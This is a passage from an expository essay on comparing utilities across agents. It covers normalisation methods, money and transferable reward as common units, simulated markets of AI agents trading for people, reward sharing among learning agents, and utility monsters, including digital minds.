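The second argument is based on how much an agent gains from a small increase in its weight when we know nothing about the other agents' preferences. The chance that the increase changes the choice between outcomes A and B is proportional to the agent's utility difference between them. If the choice changes, the agent gains that difference, so its expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. Averaging the squared differences over all pairs of outcomes gives twice the variance of the agent's utility,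 so agents have the same expected gain when they have the same variance. If we counted only the chance of changing the decision, and not the size of the gain, we would instead equalise the average absolute difference between outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the size as well, and prefer variance partly because both of their arguments can support it.

### Normalising each decision separately

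Range or variance can be calculated over the options in the current decision or over all the decisions an agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the narrow and broad versions, and they prove that every narrow method can produce cycles. Consider three agents and three options:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

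If only two options are available and each agent prefers one to the other, a narrow method gives all these preferences the same size, so the sum reduces to a majority vote. Agents 1 and 3 prefer B to A, agents 1 and 2 prefer C to B, and agents 2 and 3 prefer A to C. The planner therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Peitler and Schlag's menu rule also has this problem, which is one reason they do not recommend it for governments that decide on policies one after another.

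A broad method avoids these cycles because each agent keeps the same scale across all decisions. It also lets an agent have more at stake in some decisions than in others, whereas a narrow method gives every agent equal stakes each time. But a broad method requires information about decisions that may never come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average the range or variance over all the sets of options one might face, weighting each set by its probability before any evidence came in. They accept that people will often have little idea what this average is, because they are proposing a standard for correct decisions rather than a practical procedure.

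### The charge of arbitrariness

Sen pointed out in 1970 that range normalisation is not the only rule that treats everyone's scale alike. We could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of options, this is mean-min normalisation. Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why one should equalise the distance from minimum to maximum rather than from mean to maximum.

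The axioms and the equal-say arguments both answer this charge, but they support different rules. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong (2018) describes work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord that found no rule clearly better than the others in every way. Armstrong normalises expected utility over all the policies an agent could follow. Max-mean appeals to him most, because the job of an agent with a single goal is to move the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best it can get. He concludes that range normalisation has the best formal properties, though it depends on the worst possible policy and he sees no clear reason why that policy should matter.

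Variance normalisation lacks one of these properties, that duplicate policies have no effect. In the earlier example with only P, Q and S, it favours Q. If we list Q twice, the standard deviations become 0.41 and 0.5, and P wins by about 2.46 to 2.25. A partial remedy is to give each policy a probability and split that probability between its copies, but then someone has to choose the probabilities.

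Variance also depends on distinctions that no agent cares about. Suppose two situations are equally likely. Only agent 1 has something at stake in the first, and only agent 2 in the second. A policy specifies a choice for each. Now suppose that in the second situation a distant star looks red half the time and blue the other half, and that policies may depend on its colour. A random policy then makes two independent choices for agent 2 instead of one, and their average varies less. Agent 2's variance halves, so its weight rises by about 41%. The range stays the same, because the best policy makes the best choice whatever the star's colour. Armstrong considers this a serious problem for normalising by variance, since the world is full of irrelevant details on which a policy could depend.

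### Ignoring dominated outcomes

Under range normalisation, adding an outcome that nobody wants can change the winner, as V showed. Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. Dhillon and Mertens respond by requiring a set of alternatives wide enough to include everyone's best and worst possible outcomes, so that nothing more extreme can be added. The analyst then has to decide how bad the worst possible outcome is.

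Yannai Gonczarowski and Ella Segev avoid this in *Quantifying Inefficiency* by using only the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes and lotteries that no other outcome or lottery dominates. Let Maxᵢ and Minᵢ be agent i's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier. The average normalised utility of x is

V(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − Minᵢ)/(Maxᵢ − Minᵢ),

and the inefficiency of x is the highest attainable value of V minus V(x). An outcome off the frontier can give an agent a normalised utility below 0.

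Gonczarowski and Segev derive this measure from six axioms:

- A dominated outcome is more inefficient than the one that dominates it.
- The agents' identities do not matter.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the expected inefficiency of its result.
- Removing outcomes leaves the differences in inefficiency between the others unchanged, as long as each agent's highest and lowest utilities on the frontier stay the same.
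- Combining several separate copies of the same situation leaves these differences unchanged.
- Some outcome in every situation has an inefficiency of 0.

They prove that only this measure satisfies all six axioms, up to a single choice of unit shared by every situation. The axioms imply that adding or removing dominated outcomes does not change the inefficiency of the other outcomes.

For a game, the outcomes can be combinations of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma from section 2, each player's utilities on the frontier run from 0 to 5, so V is 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.5 when one player defects alone and 0.2 for mutual defection. The equilibrium therefore has an inefficiency of 0.4. Unlike the price of anarchy, inefficiency stays the same if we multiply Row's payoffs by 2 or 10. We can also compare inefficiency between games, which we couldn't do with an ordering alone.

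In the example with P and Q, only P, Q and the lotteries between them are on the frontier. Each agent gets 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other, so P and Q tie whether or not R, S, T and V are available. The same happens whenever two agents have only two undominated outcomes, as with the warehouse's two priority rules. A tie is a reasonable result if we know nothing except that the agents disagree.

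But an undominated outcome still affects the normalisation, even when nobody selects it. Suppose the sweeper could also stay parked, so that the forklift delivers 9 pallets and the sweeper cleans nothing. This outcome is efficient, because the forklift does better than under any other policy. The forklift's returns on the frontier now run from 3 to 9 and the sweeper's from 0 to 6. V becomes about 0.58 for forklift-first and 0.5 for sweeper-first, so adding the parked policy breaks the tie between them, even though that policy itself ties for last among the three.

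### Unequal stakes

Some agents may have more to gain and lose than others. If one person's best and worst outcomes are a long healthy life and an early death, and another's are two flavours of ice cream, giving both the same utility range seems to misdescribe the situation. A broad method helps only to the extent that the wider set of outcomes includes comparable extremes for both. Normalising by variance has the same difficulty, since it makes everyone's typical difference in utility the same size.

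Peitler and Schlag illustrate the effect of such a rule with a monopolist who can charge students and adults different prices or charge everyone the same price. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Students' normalised utility | Adults' normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
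| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The single price gives the higher total surplus in dollars. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices give the higher normalised total, because the adults' gain from a single price is small compared with what they would gain if the good were free. Peitler and Schlag defend this result by arguing that the adults could compensate the students for a single price but usually don't.

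Whether unequal stakes are an objection to normalisation depends on its purpose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes: describing how people's utilities really compare, preventing someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating, and reaching an agreement when there is no fact about how the utilities compare. Equal ranges are implausible as a description of how strong people's preferences really are, but the other two purposes aim to give everyone similar influence. In moral uncertainty, one might reply that outvoting a theory isn't unfair, because fairness is owed to people. The same reply applies to a robot whose reward is only a training signal.

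Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects other reasons that computer scientists give for normalising. One is that it measures how much of their own maximum possible happiness people get, and another is that it stops people from gaining influence by reporting inflated utilities. Aziz also points out a result that does not depend on accepting the common scale. If an outcome achieves 80% of the largest possible normalised total, with utilities counted from 0, then no other outcome can raise every agent's utility by more than 25%. An outcome that did so would have a total more than 1.25 times as large, which would exceed the maximum. Rescaling an agent's utility leaves percentage gains unchanged, so this guarantee holds in any units. It is much weaker than the claim that the outcome has 80% of the maximum welfare, because it concerns only changes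 that benefit everyone.

### Choices in a multi-agent environment

A designer who wants to normalise returns has to decide which joint policies define each agent's best and worst. In the warehouse, the forklift's returns run from 2 to 8 and the sweeper's from 1 to 6. Range normalisation gives forklift-first a total of 1.2 and sweeper-first about 1.17. If we add a joint policy in which both robots stay parked and score 0, the ranges become 0 to 8 and 0 to 6. Forklift-first then totals about 1.33 and sweeper-first 1.375, so the ranking reverses. Most environments allow agents to do nothing, so a designer who includes every possible joint policy would include this one, but a designer who considers only policies that a sensible operator might use would leave it out.

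Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the set of options to each case can justify almost any choice. To prevent this, a designer can fix the set before comparing any policies and publish it with the resulting exchange rate. With the original three policies, range normalisation values a clean bay at 6/5 = 1.2 pallets, just below the 1.25 at which the verdict reverses. Readers can judge that figure even without an opinion on the normalisation method. When all four rules from the start of this section give similar rates, as they do here (about 1.17 to 1.22), the choice of statistic matters less than the choice of joint policies.

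An environment with several scenarios also requires a choice between narrow methods, which normalise each scenario separately, and broad methods, which use one scale for all of them. Suppose the sweeper can clean at most 1 bay in one scenario and 50 in another, and at worst cleans none in either. A narrow method makes the 1 bay count as much as the 50. A broad method could divide by the average range in both scenarios, which is 25.5 if they are equally common, so that each bay has the same value.

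The normalised sum also depends on the number of agents. If two small sweepers replace the large one and each cleans half the bays, the plain sum stays the same. But range normalisation gives each small sweeper a full scale, so cleaning counts double. Sweeper-first then scores higher, about 2.17 to 1.4, though the robots do the same work as before.

In a small game, a computer can list every joint policy and find the extremes exactly. In a larger environment, the designer can estimate agent i's best return by training all the agents to maximise agent i's reward, and its worst by training them to minimise it. Training rarely finds the true extremes, so the estimated range is usually too small and the agent's weight too large. This error favours the agents whose extremes are hardest to find. In the three-policy warehouse, estimating the sweeper's range as 4.7 instead of 5 would raise the value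 of a bay to about 1.28 pallets, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

Means and variances are easier to estimate, because a designer can sample policies at random. A commenter on Armstrong's post recommended variance for this reason. But the estimates depend on how the designer samples. If a task requires a long sequence of correct actions, nearly all random policies earn nothing, so the estimated standard deviation of the agent's utility is close to zero.

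Computing Gonczarowski and Segev's measure requires each agent's highest and lowest returns on the Pareto frontier. With two agents, one agent's return on the frontier is lowest where the other's is highest, so the designer can find it by maximising the other's return and breaking ties in the first agent's favour. Finding the lowest return can be harder with more agents. When n objects are allocated to n people, for example, even deciding whether a given person gets a given object in some efficient allocation is computationally intractable. Gonczarowski and Segev nevertheless found a fast algorithm for the worst object each person can get in an efficient allocation, which is enough to compute the measure.

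Finally, normalisation can give a lot of weight to an agent that hardly cares what happens. Suppose the warehouse also has a camera whose return is always between 3.00 and 3.01. Range normalisation makes that 0.01 count as much as the forklift's 6 pallets. If the camera's return never changed, the formula would divide by zero. In that case, Peitler and Schlag set the agent's normalised utility to 0, and Armstrong leaves the agent out because nothing can affect it. Under either rule, an agent's influence jumps from nothing to as much as any other agent's once it has even the slightest preference.

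Programmers often add a small constant to sᵢ to avoid dividing by very small numbers. But the constant is in the same units as the reward, so multiplying the camera's rewards by 1,000 would again change its influence. A better test compares the agent's estimated range with the statistical error in its returns, because rescaling the rewards changes both by the same factor. The designer can then leave out agents whose range could easily be due to chance. This prevents noise from getting full weight, but if the camera's 0.01 is real, the designer still has to decide whether it should count as much as 6 pallets.

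## Using money or transferable reward as the common unit

We can measure everyone's gains in something they all value and can transfer, usually money, instead of building each agent's scale from its own preferences. Economists call such a good a numeraire. If an extra dollar always adds the same amount to a given agent's utility, we can find the efficient outcomes by adding up what agents would pay, without comparing one agent's utility with another's. But this doesn't show that a dollar is worth as much to one agent as to another. When a dollar is worth more to poorer people, judging outcomes by total dollars favours the rich.

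### Willingness to pay and side payments

An agent has quasilinear utility if

uᵢ = vᵢ(x) + mᵢ,

where x is the outcome, vᵢ(x) is its value to the agent in dollars, and mᵢ is the agent's money. The agent would pay up to vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y) to get x instead of y. If all agents have utilities of this form and can pay each other, their utility is transferable: a payment of $1 lowers the payer's utility by 1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Money is then a shared unit in the sense that Caradonna and Raines define. Multiplying an agent's utility by 10 makes both the outcome and each dollar count ten times as much, so the agent would still pay the same amount.

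Suppose two AI agents act for Ann and Bob, their principals, who both want the same delivery slot. Ann would pay up to $100 for the slot and Bob up to $20. Bob has it now.

| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps the slot | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ann gets the slot and pays Bob $60 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Ann gets the slot and pays nothing | $100 | −$20 | $80 |

Any price between $20 and $100 leaves both better off, and the total gain is $80 whatever the price. If Ann pays nothing, the total is the same, but Bob is worse off. If payments were impossible, both ways of allocating the slot would be Pareto efficient, and choosing between them would require comparing Ann's gain with Bob's loss.

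The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Suppose that outcome y has a larger total value than x, by an amount S. The n agents can switch to y and give each agent i a payment of

vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y) + S/n,

where a negative payment means that the agent pays. The first two terms cancel the agent's gain or loss from the switch, and the last gives it an equal share of the surplus. The payments add up to −S + S = 0, so the agents need no outside money. Everyone gains S/n, which means that x was not efficient. If x already has the largest total value, no switch can help one agent without hurting another, because payments don't change the total.

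This argument assumes that agents can afford the payments and know each other's values. If Bob overestimates what Ann would pay and holds out for $110, they lose the whole $80. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem shows that when the buyer's and seller's values are private, no voluntary mechanism that balances its budget and rewards honest reports can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

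### When money matters more to the poor

Suppose Ann has $100,000, Bob has $10,000, and each has a utility of ln m, where m is their money. A medical appointment would add 0.1 to either person's utility. The most each would pay is the price p at which ln(m − p) + 0.1 = ln m, so p = m(1 − e^(−0.1)). This is about $9,516 for Ann and $952 for Bob. Measuring the benefits in dollars makes Ann's ten times as large as Bob's, even though the appointment adds the same utility for both.

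Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, made a similar complaint about Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who added up people's gains in money but ignored the different worth of money to rich and poor. He thought their own principles required them to account for this difference.

The efficient allocation can also depend on who owns what at the start. If Bob is poor, he might be able to offer only $20 for the delivery slot, yet refuse to sell it for less than $150. Ann would then keep the slot if she started with it, but her $100 wouldn't be enough to buy it from Bob if he started with it. With quasilinear utility, Ann would end up with the slot in both cases.

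### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846 made bread cheaper but cost landlords money. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that we can call this a gain for the community only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins considered unwarranted. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to compare utilities. He counted a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

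Hicks supported Kaldor's test. He compared measuring an economy's efficiency to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights, and he saw no reason to prefer any one set, including equal weights. The Kaldor–Hicks test seemed to avoid having to choose them.

Moving the slot from Bob to Ann passes the test whether or not she pays him. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Vilfredo Pareto had taken a stricter view in 1894, that compensation should matter only if someone actually pays it. Kaldor thought that whether to pay the landlords was a political question, on which economists had no special authority. His successors often add that each project should create the largest total gain, while taxes and benefits handle distribution. This division of labour is reasonable if the government does redistribute. Otherwise,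 the same people can lose from project after project because they can't afford to outbid the others.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also contradict itself. Suppose Ann values one apple as much as two loaves of bread, while Bob values one loaf as much as two apples. A new policy changes both the supply of food and who gets it.

| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 apples | 10 apples and 6 loaves |
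| New policy | 6 apples and 10 loaves | 2 loaves |

Under the new policy, Ann could give Bob 9 loaves. He would then have 11 loaves, which he values as much as his original 10 apples and 6 loaves. She would keep 6 apples and a loaf, which is better than her original 2 apples, so the new policy passes the test. Going back to the old policy also passes, because Bob could then give Ann 9 apples. She would have 11 apples, which she values as much as 6 apples and 10 loaves, and he would keep an apple and 6 loaves, which is better than 2 loaves.

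Scitovsky's remedy was to call a change an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The new policy doesn't meet this condition, but if Ann actually gives Bob the 9 loaves, the result does, even though the total supply of food is the same. Paul Samuelson therefore proposed in 1950 that we compare everything that could be achieved under each policy by redistribution, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains. By his standard, one policy is better than another only if, for every possible distribution of goods under the other policy, it allows a distribution that would be better for everyone, so few policies are likely to qualify.

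Transferable utility rules out these reversals. The two people's dollar utilities add up to their total money plus $100 if Ann has the slot, or plus $20 if Bob has it. Redistributing the money changes neither sum, so it can't change which is larger.

Without transferable utility, sums of money gains can be inconsistent too. A person's compensating variation is the most they could pay after a change and still be as well off as before. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that if relative prices change, these amounts can add up to a positive total both for a change and for its reversal. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists cases where adding money gains is consistent, such as when there is only one good or when relative prices stay the same. Cost–benefit studies usually assume constant relative prices.

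### A tax choice that depends on the money measure

Measuring everyone's utility at the same prices does not solve this problem. A household's money-metric utility is the amount it would need to spend at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines give an example in which adding these amounts reverses a choice between two taxes.

Three households buy two goods, each with a price of 1. The households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first good. Tax A raises the price of the first good, and tax B raises the price of the second. Small taxes of either kind would raise the same revenue. Caradonna and Raines measure utility in proportional increases in consumption, a unit that all three households share. They compare this measure with money-metric utilities at reference prices of 2 and 1.

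| | Total loss under tax A | Total loss under tax B | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities with a shared unit | 15/23 ≈ 0.65 | 15/17 ≈ 0.88 | A |
| Money-metric utilities | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |

The third household, which is the richest and buys most of the first good, causes the reversal. With the shared unit, a 1% fall in consumption counts equally for every household. The money metric gives the third household 3 times the weight of the first, partly because it has twice the income and partly because the reference prices make its favourite good expensive. If we used the actual prices as reference prices, both taxes would cause a loss of 1. If we swapped the reference prices to 1 and 2, the losses would be about 1.21 and 1.44, and tax A would be better.

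Caradonna and Raines conclude that the money-metric sum is incoherent, because no common unit could produce these three utility functions. They quote Samuelson, who called such sums a "perversion". However, the example does not prove that tax A is right. Someone who thinks a 1% loss matters more to a poor household could also reject the shared unit.

### AI agents that buy and sell for people

Researchers have begun to test markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of people. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, talks to their agents and pays for an order. The customer's utility from an order is

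value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items that the customer wants, and measure consumer welfare by adding up these utilities in dollars.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total. With a more realistic search tool, showing an agent 100 results instead of 3 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues also found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones.

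These percentages depend on how the researchers assigned values. A customer who wants a $30 meal and pays the average price gains $30, while one who wants a $10 meal gains $10. Failing the first customer therefore lowers total welfare three times as much as failing the second, however hungry the second is. The total also leaves out the businesses, so if a restaurant charges $2 less, the total rises by $2 even though the restaurant loses $2.

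*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports gains for both firms and consumers. In one simulated market, all firms sell the same product and the total surplus is always 260 per period, so prices determine only how firms and consumers divide it. In another, high prices also stop some customers from buying. There, the pricing agents at first lost 12.9% of the total surplus possible at the competitive equilibrium. Changes to the agents' information and setup reduced this loss to 0.8%. Consumers' surplus rose from 33.7 to 66.1, while the total rose by only about 14%, so most of the consumers' gain came from the firms.

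People's own valuations matter more in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because the participants traded real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents, each with a $100 budget, then negotiated in four parallel markets without further human input. People carried out the deals from one of these markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

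That $4,000 is the total of the prices, not the gain from trade. If a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay $80, the gain from the sale is $50, whether the price is $65 or $38. Anthropic observed both prices for the same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller. The larger model, Opus 4.5, sold it for $65, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 sold it for $38. The $27 difference changes how the two people split the gain, but not the total gain.

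Across items that sold more than once, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker model did, when the median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which could increase the total gain if the extra deals were worthwhile. People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a 7-point scale), so those with the weaker model may not have noticed their disadvantage.

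Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that some models get much better deals for their users than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could dominate others through better agents, and discusses remedies such as a baseline service for everyone. An evaluator who reports only the total surplus would miss this problem, because one side gains whatever the other loses on price.

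### Budgets, tokens and compute

Giving everyone the same amount of a special currency would prevent rich people from outbidding poor ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest this for AI agents that compete for shared resources such as computing power. Each user's agent would get an equal grant and bid for what its user wants, with higher bids reflecting stronger demand. The aim is to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own.

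Equal budgets do not make bids comparable as measures of benefit. Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 credits that can only be spent on bids. Ann has one request, and Bob has ten that matter equally to him. Ann can bid 100 on her request, while Bob might bid 10 on each of his, even if each would benefit him more than hers would benefit her. Like normalisation, equal budgets give people equal influence, which can be fair but does not measure how much they gain. Tomašev and colleagues add that more capable agents may still bid more effectively, and that people without agents would need to be represented in some other way.

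Others propose a unit based on what agents consume. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers charge for each one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes tokens as both a currency and an objective measure of an AI system's productivity. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *ClawCoin* (2026) that agents can't transfer tokens to each other, because tokens are tied to a particular account and vendor. They designed a transferable digital coin whose value follows the cost of using a range of models. Agents can directly compare prices quoted in this coin.

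But tokens can be a common unit for costs without being one for benefits. They could measure utility only if an extra token were worth the same amount however many an agent already had. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), one model limited to writing 115,000 tokens passed only 1 of 48 attempts to build a simulation. On two of the tasks, doubling the limit raised its successes from 1 out of 8 to 4 out of 4. The second 115,000 tokens were therefore worth far more than the first, and once an agent can finish the task, further tokens may be worth nothing. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) adds that a token's value can depend on whether it makes a later step possible or prevents an error.

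A company that pays for all its agents' computing can still add up their token costs at market prices, but it must separately assign a value to what each agent achieves.

### Learning agents that share their rewards

Agents in training can also exchange rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a fraction s of its return and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then maximises

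Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) · (the sum of the other agents' returns).

At s = 1, an agent cares only about its own return. At s = 1/n, every agent maximises the average return, and so the collective return. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate. A low level means agents have to give away much of their reward before their interests align.

Willis and colleagues estimated this level in three environments from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests. They first trained agents without exchange, then lowered s in steps and continued training. They repeated this with five random seeds and chose the largest s whose collective return was not significantly below the best.

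| Environment | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on own return relative to each other agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29–0.33 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25–0.29 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | Not applicable |

In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. The mean collective return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and one agent learned to clean full-time because it received a share of the others' apples. The estimate for Clean Up is less certain because it depends on the researchers' use of a significance threshold of 0.1. The return was lower at s = 0.29 than at s = 0.25 with a p-value of 0.06, so with the usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29–0.33, as in Commons Harvest.

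In Externality Mushrooms, some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward everyone. Exchanging rewards didn't raise the collective return, although the environment looked like a social dilemma. Self-interested agents did better in the long run by eating the mushrooms that rewarded everyone, because more of the same kind then grew.

The formula adds one agent's points directly to another's, so it assumes that their points have the same value. In the prisoner's dilemma from section 2, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players keep a fraction s, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperation is better when s is below 0.6. If we multiply Row's payoffs by k, Row gets 3ks + 3(1 − s) by cooperating and 5ks by defecting. Row then prefers to cooperate only if

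s < 3/(2k + 3).

At k = 2 this limit is 3/7, or about 0.43. Even if the players share all their rewards equally (s = 0.5), Row does better by defecting, with 5 points instead of 4.5. The game also no longer meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, because Row's defection raises the collective return.

Willis and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their agents have the same abilities, start in random places and get the same reward for each apple. In the warehouse, the forklift and the sweeper earn points for different things. If they share their rewards equally, each gets half the collective return, so both prefer to give the forklift priority. The designer can reverse this preference by multiplying the sweeper's points by 10 before the exchange.

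Money avoids this problem because each agent already has its own preferences between dollars and outcomes. The robots value each other's points only after the designer adds those points to their rewards, so the designer has to decide how many pallets a clean bay is worth before the exchange begins.

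## When one agent's large reward scale dominates the sum

If one agent's gains count for far more than everyone else's, maximising the sum means doing whatever that agent wants. Robert Nozick turned this into an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, who gain far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

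Nozick stipulated that his utility monster really does gain far more from others' sacrifices than they lose. In a table of payoffs, an agent can look like a utility monster because its designer awards 1,000 points where others award 1, or because someone exaggerated what it stands to gain. The large numbers don't give anyone a reason to make sacrifices in either case.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a planner divides 100 units of computing time among three agents to maximize their total utility. Agent i's utility from x units is wᵢx, and the scales wᵢ are 1, 1 and 1,000. Each unit adds 1,000 to the total if the third agent gets it and 1 if another agent does, so the planner gives the third agent all 100 units.

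Diminishing returns hardly help the other two agents. If an agent's utility from x units of computing time is wᵢ·ln x, its marginal utility is wᵢ/x. The total is largest when marginal utility is the same for all three agents, because otherwise the planner could raise the total by moving time to the agent with the highest marginal utility. Each agent's share is therefore proportional to its reward scale, so the third agent gets 100 × 1,000/1,002, or about 99.8 units, and the others get about 0.1 each. Compared with an equal split, the others lose 5.8 points each and the third agent gains 1,097. If utility is wᵢ√x instead, the shares are proportional to the squares of the scales, and the others get about 0.0001 units each.

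If the agents are identical and the factor of 1,000 comes only from how someone wrote the third agent's rewards, the planner should use the same unit for all three. Each agent then gets a third of the time with either curved function, and with linear utility every split has the same total. With linear utility, multiplying the gains instead of adding them also gives an equal split, whatever the scales.

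### Digital minds as utility monsters

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that computers might one day run minds that resemble Nozick's utility monster. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which are beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Fast hardware might let a mind experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, or create minds whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

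They also suggest that an engineered mind could feel pleasure far more intense than ours. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and an engineered mind needn't have this imbalance.

Superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because different agents' utilities have no common unit. Shulman and Bostrom note that giving every agent an equal say mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but might also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The other ways of being a super-beneficiary need a common measure too. We can count subjective years, for example, but we still have to decide whether a year is worth as much to one mind as to another.

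A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that outweighs a human with a population that outweighs humanity. The two cases also call for different responses, because normalisation can limit one digital mind to the influence of one human, but a million such minds would still have the influence of a million humans.

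In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts what share of digital minds' welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%, but the mean was 23.1% because some experts gave much higher figures. Sceptics thought that such minds would be hard to build and have little commercial use, or that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power. Some doubted that "1,000 times" is meaningful when the minds are so different. Some experts, however, suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects.

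### Replies to Nozick

Some utilitarians accept Nozick's conclusion. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell tries to make it more plausible by imagining a monster that starts out suffering terribly. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, Chappell thinks it very plausible that the monster should get them all. Taking resources from people who already have them is harder to justify, but he considers even that defensible, since the monster shouldn't have to suffer just because others got the resources first.

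Shulman and Bostrom agree that simple utilitarianism would require giving everything to existing super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish if it was no longer useful to them. They prefer a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, but only because digital minds are expected to create astronomical wealth.

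One can also deny that a being could gain so much. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that the monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than any life we know, and that we can't imagine this even dimly. If we could, we might be less sure of our right to equality with such a being. Chappell suggests that we actually imagine a monster whose well-being has an upper limit and rightly judge, as a utilitarian would, that it isn't worth the sacrifice.

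Making the utility monster's life longer may not make its well-being dominate the sum, because each extra year may add less value than the last. Chappell points out that it would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred more and a 50% chance of instant death. The same doubt applies to the extra subjective years of a fast digital mind. It doesn't apply to a large number of separate digital minds with lives of ordinary length, or to suffering, which Chappell thinks has no plausible limit.

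Prioritarians, who favour the worse off, can explain why Chappell's monster has a stronger claim than Nozick's. But whether priority protects the others depends on how strong it is. Suppose the three agents' well-being really is x, x and 1,000x. A planner who adds up the square roots of their well-being still gives the third agent 99.8 units. A planner who adds up the logarithms divides the time equally, because ln(1,000x) = ln 1,000 + ln x, so the third agent's larger scale only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division. Both planners have to compare levels of well-being as well as gains. Chappell also mentions Theron Pummer's problem that someone in extreme misery could become a "priority monster" whose slightest relief justifies great harm to everyone else.

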